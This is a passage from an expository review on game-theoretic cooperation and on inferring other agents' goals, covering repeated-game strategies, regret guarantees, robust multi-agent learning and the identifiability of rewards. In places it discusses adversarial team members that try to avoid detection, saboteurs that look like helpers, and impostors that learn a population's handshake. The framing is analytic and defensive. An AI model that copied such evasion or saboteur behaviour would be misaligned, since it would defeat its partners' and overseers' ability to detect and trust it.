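The tit-for-tat agents take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points instead of 3. Later mistakes can turn this into mutual defection. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that in the long run, two error-prone tit-for-tat players earn only as much as two players who choose at random, an average of 2.25 points with these payoffs.

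Generosity ends the feud, but an agent that forgives too often can be exploited. An opponent that defects once gains 2 points in that round. If it then cooperates, it loses 3 points in the next round with probability 1 − q. At q = 1/3, the expected loss is also 2 points, so any higher q makes an occasional defection profitable. A feud at this value lasts for two retaliations on average.

Win-stay-lose-shift recovers from a mistake in two rounds. Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported its unexpected success in evolutionary simulations in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*. But against an agent that always defects, it alternates between cooperating and defecting and averages only 0.5, while the defector averages 3, as much as it would get from mutual cooperation. The rule also depends on both agents moving at once. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory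 constraints* reports that when agents take turns, as people and programs often do, every stable cooperative rule that remembers only the last round must include some randomness.

Murase and Baek say the difficulty is that a player must forgive an accidental defection and punish a malicious one without knowing which it was. They searched by computer for rules that do both. No rule that uses only the last round qualifies, and only 8 of the 65,536 deterministic rules that use the last two rounds do. Among rules that use the last three rounds, about 7 trillion qualify, or one in 2.6 million.

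One of these, CAPRI, punishes a defection once and then returns to cooperation if the other agent accepts the punishment by cooperating. If the other agent does anything else, CAPRI mostly defects. Two CAPRI players recover from a mistake in two rounds, and without errors no opponent can earn more than CAPRI in the long run. The rule works without estimating intent because an agent that defected by accident, and follows the same rule, will accept one round of punishment.

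### How well simple rules do in tournaments

Axelrod ran two tournaments in which submitted programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit-for-tat won both. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports 25,000 runs of the second tournament with the 63 recovered original programs. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate version by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Every 25 rounds, Borufsen's program checks whether its opponent looks random or mostly uncooperative, and if so it starts defecting.

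Tit-for-tat won partly because of the programs it played against. Players cooperated 75% of the time on average, and many entrants had designed their programs to work well with tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, tit-for-tat finished behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth. In a tournament of 272 strategies without noise, researchers had used machine learning to train 11 of the top 16. A version of tit-for-tat designed to break cycles of retaliation came third.

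Tit-for-tat also never beats an opponent head to head, as *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* points out. It wins tournaments by doing well alongside many partners, so its success depends on how many of them are willing to cooperate.

### A guarantee against any opponent

Tit-for-tat was designed for one game. A more general guarantee uses external regret, which compares what an agent earned with what it would have earned by playing its best single action throughout, if the other agent's moves had been the same:

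external regret = the highest value, over all actions a, of the sum over rounds of [payoff of a − payoff of the action played].

Multiplicative weights is a rule that keeps this regret low against any opponent. The agent chooses each action with probability

P(action) ∝ exp(η × the total payoff that action would have earned so far).

This rule resembles the exponential rule from inverse planning, but the agent uses it to choose its own actions and needs only its own payoffs. For payoffs between 0 and 1, N actions and T rounds, setting η to √(8 ln N / T) keeps the agent's expected regret to at most √((T/2) ln N).

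Suppose two agents earn 1 each if both choose A, 0.5 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. They will play ten rounds, so η is about 0.74. If the partner plays B in the first three rounds, the agent will choose B in the fourth with probability 75%. If the partner plays A in those rounds instead, the agent will choose A with probability 90%. The agent adapts to its partner without guessing why the partner acts as it does.

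The guarantee is weak when there are few interactions, as this table for two actions shows.

| Rounds | Most the agent can expect to regret | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 18.6 | 0.02 |

External regret also doesn't account for how the other agent would have reacted. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate for ten rounds earn 30 points each. Defecting against ten cooperative moves would have earned 50, so each has a regret of 20. But tit-for-tat would have retaliated. An agent that minimises external regret in the prisoner's dilemma learns to defect, the same trap the language-model agent fell into in Liu and colleagues' version of the game.

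### Joining a population that has its own conventions

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, asked what a newcomer can achieve if it knows only a little about the agents it will meet. In their setting, two agents play the same game for a fixed number of rounds, and neither knows the other's payoffs. They call a population "socially intelligent" if it meets two conditions:

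- Its members are consistent, which means that each of them very probably has low average external regret against any partner.
- They are compatible, which means that any two of them very probably do about as well together as in some efficient equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. It is efficient if no other equilibrium is better for both.

Loftin and colleagues give an example of a strategy that meets both conditions when all members use it:

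1. For the first k rounds, the agent plays a handshake, a sequence of actions that tells the other member its type, meaning its payoffs.
2. If the other agent's actions match no known handshake, the agent switches to multiplicative weights for the rest of the game.
3. Otherwise, it follows the plan that the population has agreed on for that pair of types, and keeps track of its regret.
4. If its regret passes a threshold, it switches to multiplicative weights for good.

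With T rounds in all and a tolerated average regret of ε, the threshold is

k + ε(T − k) − √((T − k)/2 × ln N) − 1.

The first two terms are the total regret the agent will accept. The agent subtracts from this the regret that multiplicative weights might add later, and 1 for the round in which it crosses the threshold. For two actions, a four-round handshake, 1,000 further rounds and ε = 0.11, the threshold is about 94. Honest partners can also cause some regret, because the agreed plan may involve random choices, but their regret after the handshake exceeds 86 at most 5% of the time. The agent therefore rarely abandons an honest partner, and an impostor that has learned the handshake can do only limited damage.

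In a short game, the monitor is much less useful. With six rounds after the handshake, the 5% limit for honest partners is 6.7 points, more than the 6 an agent could lose. The agent can then detect a departure from the plan quickly only if the plan involves no randomness.

Such handshakes can arise without anyone designing them. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, used evolutionary algorithms to train strategies to survive in simulated populations, and some of the strategies developed handshakes that helped them resist invaders.

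#### Imitate, then commit

A newcomer that doesn't know the handshake has a one in 16 chance of guessing its four binary moves correctly, so it has to learn the population's conventions by watching members play each other. Loftin and colleagues measure the newcomer's success by how much its partner loses compared with the efficient equilibrium that is worst for that partner.

The obvious method, copying a member for the whole game, forces a newcomer to guess whenever it meets a history it has never seen, because a member's next move can depend on everything that has happened so far. With two players and two actions each, a round has 4 possible results, so there are 256 possible histories after four rounds and more than a trillion after 20.

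Under the imitate-then-commit strategy, the newcomer copies a member only for the first few rounds, until the pair's average play is close to an efficient equilibrium. It then picks one of its partner's actions at random, in proportion to how often the partner chose it, and works out what mix of actions it played itself in the rounds when the partner chose that action. It plays that mix for the rest of the game.

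Suppose that in the A and B game the pair has chosen A together in half of the opening rounds and B together in the other half, for an average payoff of 0.75. The newcomer tosses a coin and commits to A or B from then on. A consistent partner will soon match it, because doing anything else would cause regret. The partner then earns either 1 or 0.5 per round with equal probability, so its expected payoff is still 0.75. More generally, a partner that responds well to the commitment can expect at least as much as it was already getting, and the newcomer doesn't need to know the partner's payoffs for this to work.

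The number of games the newcomer has to watch grows exponentially with the length of the imitation phase, but not with the length of the whole game. For two actions, three types and a 5% error, Loftin and colleagues' bound implies about 16 million recorded games for four rounds of imitation, and more than 4 quintillion for 20 rounds. These are worst-case figures. The newcomer can watch the games in advance, and then needs only a few rounds with each new partner.

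#### Why self-interest is not enough

If the members are consistent but not compatible, the newcomer may fail to learn to cooperate no matter how much it watches. Agents with low regret can settle into any pattern in which neither would have done better with one fixed action, and some of these patterns are bad for both. For instance, a population might always end up choosing B together. Even unlimited recordings of this population would show only B, so the newcomer couldn't learn from them how to reach a better outcome. If it knew that its partner also preferred A, it could commit to A and wait for the partner to follow. But payoffs are private, and these agents have no reason to reveal them. Loftin and colleagues show that the newcomer can at least avoid an outcome that is worse for both than the pattern it has watched.

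Members of a population that is compatible but not consistent cooperate well with each other but may punish a single wrong move for the rest of the game, as Grim does. The newcomer then has to imitate them perfectly to the end, which is exponentially hard. An earlier impossibility theorem shows that ruling out Grim would not remove this danger.

Even with both conditions, the theory guarantees no better outcome than the best equilibrium of a single round. The only equilibrium of a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so a population that always defects counts as socially intelligent. A population of tit-for-tat players does not, because its cooperation has high external regret. The theory is therefore most useful in games where agents need to coordinate, and it does little to explain how to sustain cooperation when each agent is tempted to defect.

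### An adversary with an unknown objective

One member of a team may break down or come under an attacker's control without the others knowing which member it is or what it is trying to do. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, argue that training the team against the worst possible attacker makes it too cautious when everyone cooperates, and badly prepared for an adversary whose goal is something other than making the team fail.

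Their method, BATPAL, sorts adversaries by the harm they do and ignores their motives. It compares the team's score with an adversary present to its normal score and to the lowest score that member could cause:

severity = (normal score − score with this adversary) / (normal score − lowest possible score).

If a team normally scores 100, and a member could drag it down to 20, then behaviour that brings the score to 60 has a severity of 0.5, because it causes half of the largest possible loss. A faulty robot and a deliberate saboteur can have the same severity. Kazari and Dán divided this scale into four levels and trained the team against the worst adversary at each level. During play, every agent estimates which member, if any, is adversarial and at which level, and its policy takes these beliefs as input.

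The table gives the share of battles won by a team of five in a StarCraft scenario. The team in the last column knew its adversary and had trained against it, while the other methods had not trained against these adversaries. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) introduced the worst-case method in the second column. The agents in this method form beliefs about who is adversarial but assume that any adversary wants to do as much damage as possible.

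| Adversary | BATPAL | Worst case only | Ordinary training | Adversary known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Minimises the team's reward | 72% | 35% | 0% | 75% |
| Also tries to avoid detection | 52% | 27% | 10% | 83% |
| Tries harder to avoid detection | 71% | 56% | 38% | 90% |

BATPAL's performance did not suffer when every member cooperated. In a foraging game without an adversary, it scored 1.00 and the worst-case method scored 0.59, on a scale where 0 was the poorest result in the comparison. However, another robust method did better than BATPAL against the stealthiest adversary in the StarCraft scenario, winning 74% of battles.

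These teams still needed beliefs about other agents. Without them, BATPAL's win rate against the reward-minimising adversary fell from 72% to 33%. A version that received the adversary's true severity level in place of its own estimate won only 34% of the time. Kazari and Dán explain that the level describes how harmful an attack is but not how the attacker behaves, so knowing it may not help much against an unfamiliar attack. The experiments support estimating a partner's effects instead of its goals, but not ignoring the partner.

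### Acting while the verdict is "unknown"

An agent often has to act before it can classify its partner. Let R be the payoff if it trusts a partner that cooperates, S the payoff if the partner betrays it, and P the payoff if it abstains. If the partner cooperates with probability p, trusting pays more on average than abstaining when pR + (1 − p)S is greater than P, or

p > (P − S) / (R − S).

With R = 4, S = −10 and P = 0, the threshold is 10/14, or 71%. This is the earlier rule L / (G + L), with a gain of 4 and a loss of 10.

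The agent can apply this rule without deciding which type its partner is. Suppose it has seen one generous and one self-interested choice, and gives its partner a 47% chance of being cooperative, 47% of being neutral and 6% of being competitive. If these types would cooperate on the next task with probabilities of 95%, 60% and 5%, the overall probability of cooperation is 73%, and the agent should trust. If a neutral partner would cooperate only 50% of the time, the overall probability is 68%, and the agent should abstain.

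Changing the terms of the interaction can help more than further inference. Halving every payoff halves the possible loss but leaves the threshold for trusting at 71%. Checking the partner's work is better. If checks reduce the gain from cooperation by 1 and limit the total loss to 3, the payoffs become 3 and −3 and the threshold falls to 50%. At a 68% chance of cooperation, trusting with checks has an average payoff of about 1.1, compared with about −0.5 without them. Above 87.5%, trusting without checks has the higher average payoff.

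The rule also assumes that the agents meet once. If ten rounds remain and the partner either always cooperates or always defects, one trial will show which. The agent risks 10 to gain 40, so the trial is worthwhile if the chance of a cooperative partner is above 20%. A partner that cooperates early to cheat later would invalidate this calculation.

### Misplaced trust and needless hostility

With the payoffs above, an agent loses 10 by trusting the wrong partner and 4 by refusing a good one. These figures make caution look better than it is, because an agent that trusts the wrong partner finds out and can change its mind. One that refuses everybody never learns who would have cooperated, so it can keep making the same mistake indefinitely.

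An agent that defects out of caution can also cause the behaviour it feared. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that its partner is hostile, and defects three times to be safe. The partner, which is playing tit-for-tat, cooperates once and then defects twice. The observer assumes that cooperative agents cooperate 90% of the time and hostile ones 10%, regardless of how it plays. By Bayes' rule, it now gives hostility a probability of 79%. This inference would be correct if the partner's moves didn't depend on the observer's, but the partner defected both times in response to the observer's own defections.

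Abstaining provokes less than attacking does, but an agent can drive a partner away without any hostile intent. In *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025) imagine an AI assistant that assigns work unfairly to people who have mentioned personal constraints. The team stops mentioning such constraints, and the assistant hasn't learned to ask about them because it was trained on conversations between people. With less information, it is likely to assign work even worse, and eventually the team's leader stops using it. Çelikok and colleagues suggest that training an assistant only to imitate people may not prepare it for this, since people react differently to its mistakes than to a human colleague's.

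The best response to a suspected defection depends on how likely it is that the defection was a mistake and how easily the agent can undo its own reaction. CAPRI punishes only once, which is easy to reverse. Switching permanently to multiplicative weights limits losses to an impostor, but it also ends the agreed plan with an honest partner who triggered the switch by chance.

### What the agent gives up

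An agent that relies on guarantees gives up the gains from treating partners differently. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every setting. In tournaments with a little noise, the best was DBS, whose median finish was first place. DBS builds a model of its opponent, and when a move contradicts the model, it waits to see whether the opponent repeats the move before concluding that the opponent has changed. They also found that winners tended to cooperate about as often as the average player in their tournament, so even the choice of a simple rule depends on who else is playing.

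Fixed rules also work only when the same situation recurs, which never happens in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' Game Generator. Even multiplicative weights can adjust to an opponent only if past payoffs help predict payoffs in the next round.

An agent can protect its own payoff without knowing what its partner wants, but it usually needs that knowledge to help its partner. In Dafoe and colleagues' example of the two researchers, Row cannot learn which problem Column prefers from any guarantee about Row's own payoff. If the two choose only once, Row also has no later round in which to correct a bad choice.

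## Whether behaviour determines goals

An observer that matches agents to types or relies on guarantees doesn't need to know their goals, but inverse planning works only if behaviour reveals them. Often several goals explain the same action equally well.

In the earlier three-option choice, an agent might pick A, which gives 5 points to each party, over B, which gives it 6 and the other party 1. By picking A, it gives up 1 point and the other party gains 4. Concern for the other party is one explanation for this seemingly generous choice, but there are others.

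| Explanation | Why the agent picks A | When it would stop picking A |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the other | Its λ is above 0.25 | The other no longer gains from A |
| Unusual taste | It enjoys A's task by more than 1 point | Another option comes with that task |
| Expected repayment | It expects more than 1 point back later | Nobody can trace the choice to it |
| False belief | It wrongly thinks A pays it more than 6 | Someone corrects it |
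| Slip | It meant to pick B | It chooses again |

An agent that expects repayment might be an honest trader, or it might be pretending to be generous to win trust it can abuse later.

A goal is identifiable if unlimited data on behaviour would single it out. More data can't distinguish two explanations that give the same probability to everything the observer might see, so identifiability depends on which situations the data cover. An observer that only ever sees the agent choose from this menu, in public, can rule out a slip but none of the other four explanations.

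### Different rewards behind the same policy

A reward function assigns a payoff to each action in each situation an agent might face. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of all reward functions that make a given policy, or rule for choosing actions, optimal. The set always includes the function that gives 0 for everything, since every policy then earns the same payoff. Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when payoffs depend only on the situation, a policy is optimal exactly when each action it picks leads, on average, to situations at least as valuable as any other action would. Many reward functions satisfy this condition for the same policy.

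Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding 10 to every payoff, or doubling them all, changes the numbers but not what the agent prefers. Potential shaping is more troublesome because it changes what the agent seems to want. It moves payoff between an action and the situation that follows:

new payoff = old payoff + Φ(situation now) − γ × expected Φ(next situation).

Here Φ can be any function that gives each situation a number, and γ is the weight the agent puts on the next step relative to the present one. Shaping subtracts in advance what the next situation will add, so the total value of every action available in a situation changes by the same amount, and the agent's choices stay the same.

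Suppose an agent can share some data or keep it. If it shares, its colleagues will trust it afterwards. Let γ be 1, and let Φ be 4 when the agent is trusted and 0 otherwise. Shaping turns the first agent below into the second.

| | Enjoys sharing | Wants to be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for sharing | 3 | −1 |
| Payoff for keeping | 1 | 1 |
| Later payoff if trusted | 0 | 4 |
| Later payoff if not trusted | 0 | 0 |
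| Total from sharing | 3 | 3 |
| Total from keeping | 1 | 1 |

If both agents follow the exponential rule with β = 1, each shares 88% of the time, so an observer can't tell which is which, however many choices they see. But if sharing becomes anonymous and no longer earns trust, the first agent still shares 88% of the time, while the second shares only 12%.

Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, for a single agent that follows the exponential rule, with β, γ and the effects of each action known, two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Economists deal with this ambiguity by fixing the payoff of one action in every situation in advance. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, for example, the fixed payoff was the cost of a new engine. This gives a unique answer, but one that is reliable only if the fixed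 payoff is accurate. An observer that set the later payoff from being trusted to 0 would conclude that both agents enjoy sharing, and would mispredict the second agent's behaviour once sharing became anonymous.

### Goals and competence

So far the observer has known how the agent turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that knowledge. They call the rule that turns a reward function into a policy the "planner", and it includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour that the planner and the reward function produce together. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can produce any behaviour if it is paired with the right planner.

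Suppose an agent in a maze always moves obstacles out of its partner's way. At least three kinds of agent would do this.

| What the agent wants | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Its partner to succeed | Takes the best action for its goal | Clears the path |
| Its partner to fail | Takes the worst action for its goal | Clears the path |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | Clears the path |

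A helper and a failed saboteur can therefore look identical. Under the exponential rule, reversing the signs of both β and every payoff in a single decision leaves β × Q unchanged, and so every choice probability stays the same. An observer that assumes β is positive rules out the saboteur before seeing any behaviour. Watching the agent in new situations can expose potential shaping, but it cannot distinguish these two agents, because they would act alike in all of them.

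When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for goals. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Any such program contains enough information to produce the agent's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that describes the behaviour alone. Describing an agent that wants nothing and follows a habit takes a program hardly longer than that, so this is among the simplest explanations. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify each bias and its strength, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture, and support it by noting that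 nobody who has looked for a simple theory of human rationality has found one.

The saboteur is about as simple as the helper, since changing two signs in the helper's description gives the saboteur's. A common simplicity prior halves an agent's probability for each extra bit in its program, so even a ten-bit difference would favour one agent by about a thousand to one. But which agent it favoured would depend on the programming language, so the difference would not be evidence about the agent.

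A saboteur that would fail in every possible situation is no threat to a partner who only needs to predict it, but one that has only failed so far is dangerous. For example, an agent might try to delete a colleague's work, have the wrong folder name, and instead clear out old files that were slowing the colleague down. It looks helpful until it learns the right name. Telling saboteurs from helpers also matters to anyone who wants to help an agent get what it wants, because better tools would make a helper more useful and a saboteur more harmful. With no assumption about the planner, whatever the observer does on the agent's behalf, some reward function fits the evidence and makes the observer's regret at least half the largest possible.

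Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that it can't learn these from behaviour alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

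### Allowing for ordinary mistakes

Researchers who use inverse planning reply that modest assumptions about error are enough to infer much about an agent's goals. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a model that infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases together. The model allows for random noise, false beliefs, and a bias that makes people give in to temptation. An agent with this bias divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the bias.

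Suppose k is 1, and an agent values a meal at a vegetarian café at 18 and a donut at 10. At the start, the donut shop is three steps away and the café is five. The donut is then worth 10/4 = 2.5 to the agent and the meal is worth 18/6 = 3, so it heads for the café. Its route passes the donut shop. There, the donut is worth 10 and the meal, still two steps away, is worth only 18/3 = 6, so the agent buys the donut. An observer that allows only for random errors would infer that the agent prefers donuts. A "naive" agent with this bias doesn't foresee the temptation, while a "sophisticated" one does and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

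In one test, an agent went to a donut shop twice and a café once, taking a detour on the café trip. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed. A version without the bias inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise. Both figures are close to even, and the test compared the model with human opinion, not with anyone's actual preferences. Still, the results show that the option an agent chooses most often is not necessarily the one it values most.

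Usually, more than one explanation fit the agent's behaviour. When the agent took the detour past a closed noodle shop, it might have been avoiding donuts, or wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the detour in their own words, and the model's three most likely explanations were also people's top three. Allowing for mistakes can keep an observer from being confidently wrong, but it often leaves several explanations possible.

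It is hard to know which mistakes to allow for when inferring the goals of an unfamiliar AI system. Evans and colleagues drew on decades of research on people to decide which mistakes to allow for, but perhaps nobody has studied the errors of a new program. Suppose an observer thinks an agent is 90% likely to be a helper and 10% likely to be a saboteur, and then the agent ruins a partner's work. A saboteur would do this 90% of the time, and so would a helper that misunderstood its tool, while a helper that understood the tool would do it 2% of the time.

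| Share of helpers that misunderstand the tool | Chance that the agent is a helper |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 30% | 74% |

For a human colleague, the observer could estimate that share from experience. For an unfamiliar program, the observer might have no basis for choosing between 1% and 30%, and its verdict depends almost entirely on that choice. It can test for ignorance by explaining the tool and watching the program's next job. If 10% was the right figure and the explanation works, another ruined job would lower the probability that the program is a helper from 52% to 2%. A good result would raise it to 91% if saboteurs do the job properly 10% of the time. This test distinguishes ignorance from hostility, but it still relies on the assumption that an agent with correct beliefs will act to further its goals.

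### What one pattern of play shows

When several agents interact, each one's best action also depends on what the others do, which creates a further kind of ambiguity. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) studies the set of reward functions that fit an observed equilibrium. Suppose two hunters always hunt stag together. This shows only that neither would do better by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. It puts no limit on their payoffs when the other hunts hare, so games that differ in those payoffs can all fit the same behaviour.

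| Game | Both hunt stag | Agent alone hunts stag | Agent alone hunts hare | Both hunt hare | Agent's best reply if the other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stag hunt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Hare |
| Stag is always better | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Stag |
| Closer to Chicken | 2 | −1 | 2 | −10 | Stag |

An observer could watch perfect cooperation indefinitely and still not know what either hunter would do if the other stopped cooperating.

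Agents reveal more when their choices vary. In a quantal response equilibrium, every agent follows the exponential rule, given how often the others take each action. Freihaut and Ramponi give an example in which two hunters have the same payoffs but different β values. The hunter with a β of 0.5 hunts stag 78% of the time, and the one with a β of 1 does so 89% of the time. An observer can work out from these figures that the payoff for stag is 3 higher than for hare when the other hunts stag, and 1 lower when the other hunts hare. The observer can't recover the four payoffs themselves, but can reject the two false games above.

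This worked because the hunters shared the same four payoffs. In general, there are more unknown payoffs than behaviour can determine. Two players with three actions each have 18 payoffs between them, but their choice frequencies supply only four independent numbers. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, which reduces the 18 payoffs to nine. Even then, the players' choices can determine the payoffs only if all nine depend on at most four unknown quantities. When they can't, the paper's method returns every set of payoffs that fits the choices.

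To infer more about agents' goals, an observer needs more varied data or stronger assumptions. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) uses records of agents that are still learning, because their changing choices can distinguish payoff rules that lead to the same equilibrium. Changing who plays with whom also makes the data more varied.

### Watching agents with different partners

In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) ask when an observer can separate what an agent wants for itself from how much it cares about others. Their model extends λ to groups, so an agent values its own payoff plus λ times the average payoff of the other members. Each agent's own payoff depends only on its own action and the current situation, so agents help or harm each other by changing later situations.

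Suppose a chef loses 1 point by passing a tomato to a partner, who can then cook a soup. The chef might value the soup at 3 for itself and have λ = 0, or it might not care about soup but have λ = 1. The table shows how often each chef would pass the tomato with different partners if β = 1.

| Partner's value for the soup | Chef likes soup | Chef cares about the partner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 88% |
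| 0 | 88% | 27% |
| 6 | 88% | 99% |

The observer can't tell the two chefs apart from their behaviour with the first partner. It can if it also sees them with a second partner whose tastes are different, provided it knows those tastes. Usually it has to infer them too, from the partner's behaviour, which may itself reflect concern for others. Villin and Dimitrakakis work out what the observer can learn in each case.

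| What the observer has | What it can't determine |
|---|---|
| One group, every λ known | Potential shaping of each agent's payoffs |
| One agent in two groups, every λ known | An amount added to that agent's payoffs, which may vary by situation unless its λ is 0 |
| Every agent in two groups, every λ known | A constant added to each agent's payoffs |
| Every agent in two groups, no λ known | A constant added to each agent's payoffs |

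So one group isn't enough even for an observer that already knows how altruistic everyone is. An observer that doesn't know λ is at no disadvantage once it has seen every agent in two suitable groups, because it can then work out each λ exactly. This doesn't take many groups. Three agents who work in pairs need three pairings, and the five agents on the project described at the start would need at least five groups.

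Apart from the first row, these results depend on a rank condition, which requires the two groups to differ enough. A partner's behaviour affects where the agent's actions lead. For example, passing a tomato leads to soup with one partner and to a tomato left on the counter with another. Potential shaping can disguise an agent's payoffs only if the disguise fits where the agent's actions lead. The condition holds when those actions lead to such different outcomes in the two groups that the only disguise that fits both is adding a constant. If the second partner acts just like the first, the condition fails and the second group adds no information. In the earlier data-sharing example, anonymity similarly changed where sharing led.

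To prove that λ is identifiable, Villin and Dimitrakakis suppose that the observer has the wrong λ for one agent and still tries to explain everything it has seen. It would have to make up for the error in one of three ways:

- It could change how much the agent values future situations. The rank condition allows only a constant change, whereas the error from a wrong λ varies with the partners' payoffs in each situation.
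- It could change the agent's own payoffs. The correction would have to be different in each group, but the agent has the same payoffs in both.
- It could scale the partners' payoffs up or down to cancel the error. But the observer has also watched each partner in two groups, and the scaled payoffs would no longer explain what the partners did.

None of these works, so only the true λ fits. The first step needs partners whose payoffs vary between situations, which the rank condition doesn't guarantee. If every partner were indifferent to every outcome, λ would not affect the agent's behaviour, so it could not be inferred from any number of groups.

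#### Tests in random games and a kitchen

Real data are finite, and the rank condition is hard to check, so Villin and Dimitrakakis built two Bayesian methods that combine evidence from several groups. The direct method assumes that agents are in a quantal response equilibrium and calculates how likely their actions are under each possible set of payoffs and λs. The policy-first method estimates how each agent behaves in each group, then gives more weight to payoffs and λs for which the exponential rule predicts similar behaviour.

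They tested both on randomly generated games with three players, 512 situations and five actions. The four agents could form four different groups of three. The observer had 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, whether these came from one group or all four. Random guessing would produce an error of 1 in the table. The last two rows are existing methods that Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted to include λ.

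| Method | Groups | Error in λ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-first | Four | 0.024 |
| Policy-first | One | 0.352 |
| Direct | Four | 0.040 |
| Direct | One | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | One | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | One | 3.313 |

With the policy-first method, using four groups cut the error in λ by a factor of about 15 and the error in the agents' own payoffs by a factor of about seven. The direct method did surprisingly well with one group, probably because the simulated agents behaved exactly as it assumed and its prior favoured some payoffs over others that fit equally well. It was less reliable in four-player games, where inference was extremely difficult from a single group and much easier from five.

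The second test used a small kitchen based on Overcooked, with 3,420 possible situations. One chef earned points for delivering soup, another for cooking it, and a third for both. Every chef was selfish or slightly hostile, with λ between −0.25 and 0. The observer received 1,000 recordings, either from one pair of chefs or from all three pairs. Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the inferred payoffs, and varied its λ across the whole range from hostile to altruistic.

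| Error | Policy-first, three pairs | Policy-first, one pair | MAMQL, one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| In λ | 0.008 | 0.076 | 0.080 |
| In the chefs' own payoffs | 0.016 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| In the AI partner's behaviour | 0.082 | 0.340 | 0.254 |
| In how well the remaining chef did | 0.025 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

The policy-first method could produce a helpful partner from observations of only unfriendly chefs, because it had learned what each chef wanted separately from how the chefs treated each other. With MAMQL, raising the AI partner's λ didn't help the remaining chef and sometimes made things worse. An agent that intends to help can do harm if it is wrong about what its partner wants.

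These tests used far more than a handful of interactions. The kitchen recordings alone contained a million steps, and the observer also knew how every action changed the situation.

#### Strangers and reciprocators

The result assumes that agents know one another's payoffs. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who know each other well, but it is doubtful for strangers. According to *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), people tend to assume that others share their preferences and don't correct enough for the difference. Suppose the chef who cares about others, with λ = 1 and no interest in soup, works with two partners. One values soup at 3 and the other at 6, but the chef believes that both value it at 3. The chef will pass the tomato to each equally often. An observer that knows the partners' true values will see that the second partner's greater interest made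 no difference, and will wrongly conclude that the chef has λ = 0 and likes soup.

The model also assumes that each agent has the same λ towards everyone, which rules out reciprocators. Suppose a chef who places no value on soup has λ = 1 towards the trusted partner, who values it at 3, and λ = 0 towards the distrusted partner, who values it at 6. The chef will pass the tomato to the first 88% of the time and to the second 27% of the time. The only single λ that fits is −1, combined with a personal value of 6 for soup, since 6 − 3 = 3 and 6 − 6 = 0, so the observer would classify a conditional cooperator as competitive. Allowing a separate λ for each partner would avoid this error, but each new partner would then add an unknown as well as evidence, and changing partners would no longer be enough to separate an agent's tastes from its concern for others.

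## How many interactions are needed, and which ones tell the most

Even when behaviour does distinguish two types, the observer may need three observations or more than a hundred. To work out how many, statisticians measure each observation by its log-likelihood ratio,

ln [P(observation | first type) / P(observation | second type)].

Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods, so their logarithms add. The observer starts with the natural logarithm of the prior odds and adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for each observation. A total of 0 means even odds, and a total of 4.6 means odds of about 99 to 1 in favor of the first type.

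### Six observations or 125

Suppose cooperators give 90% of the time when they have the chance, and selfish agents give 30% of the time. A gift adds ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10 to the case for "cooperator". A refusal adds ln(0.1/0.7) = −1.95, which is a larger step because cooperators so rarely refuse. If the agent really is a cooperator, each observation adds on average

0.9 × 1.10 − 0.1 × 1.95 = 0.79.

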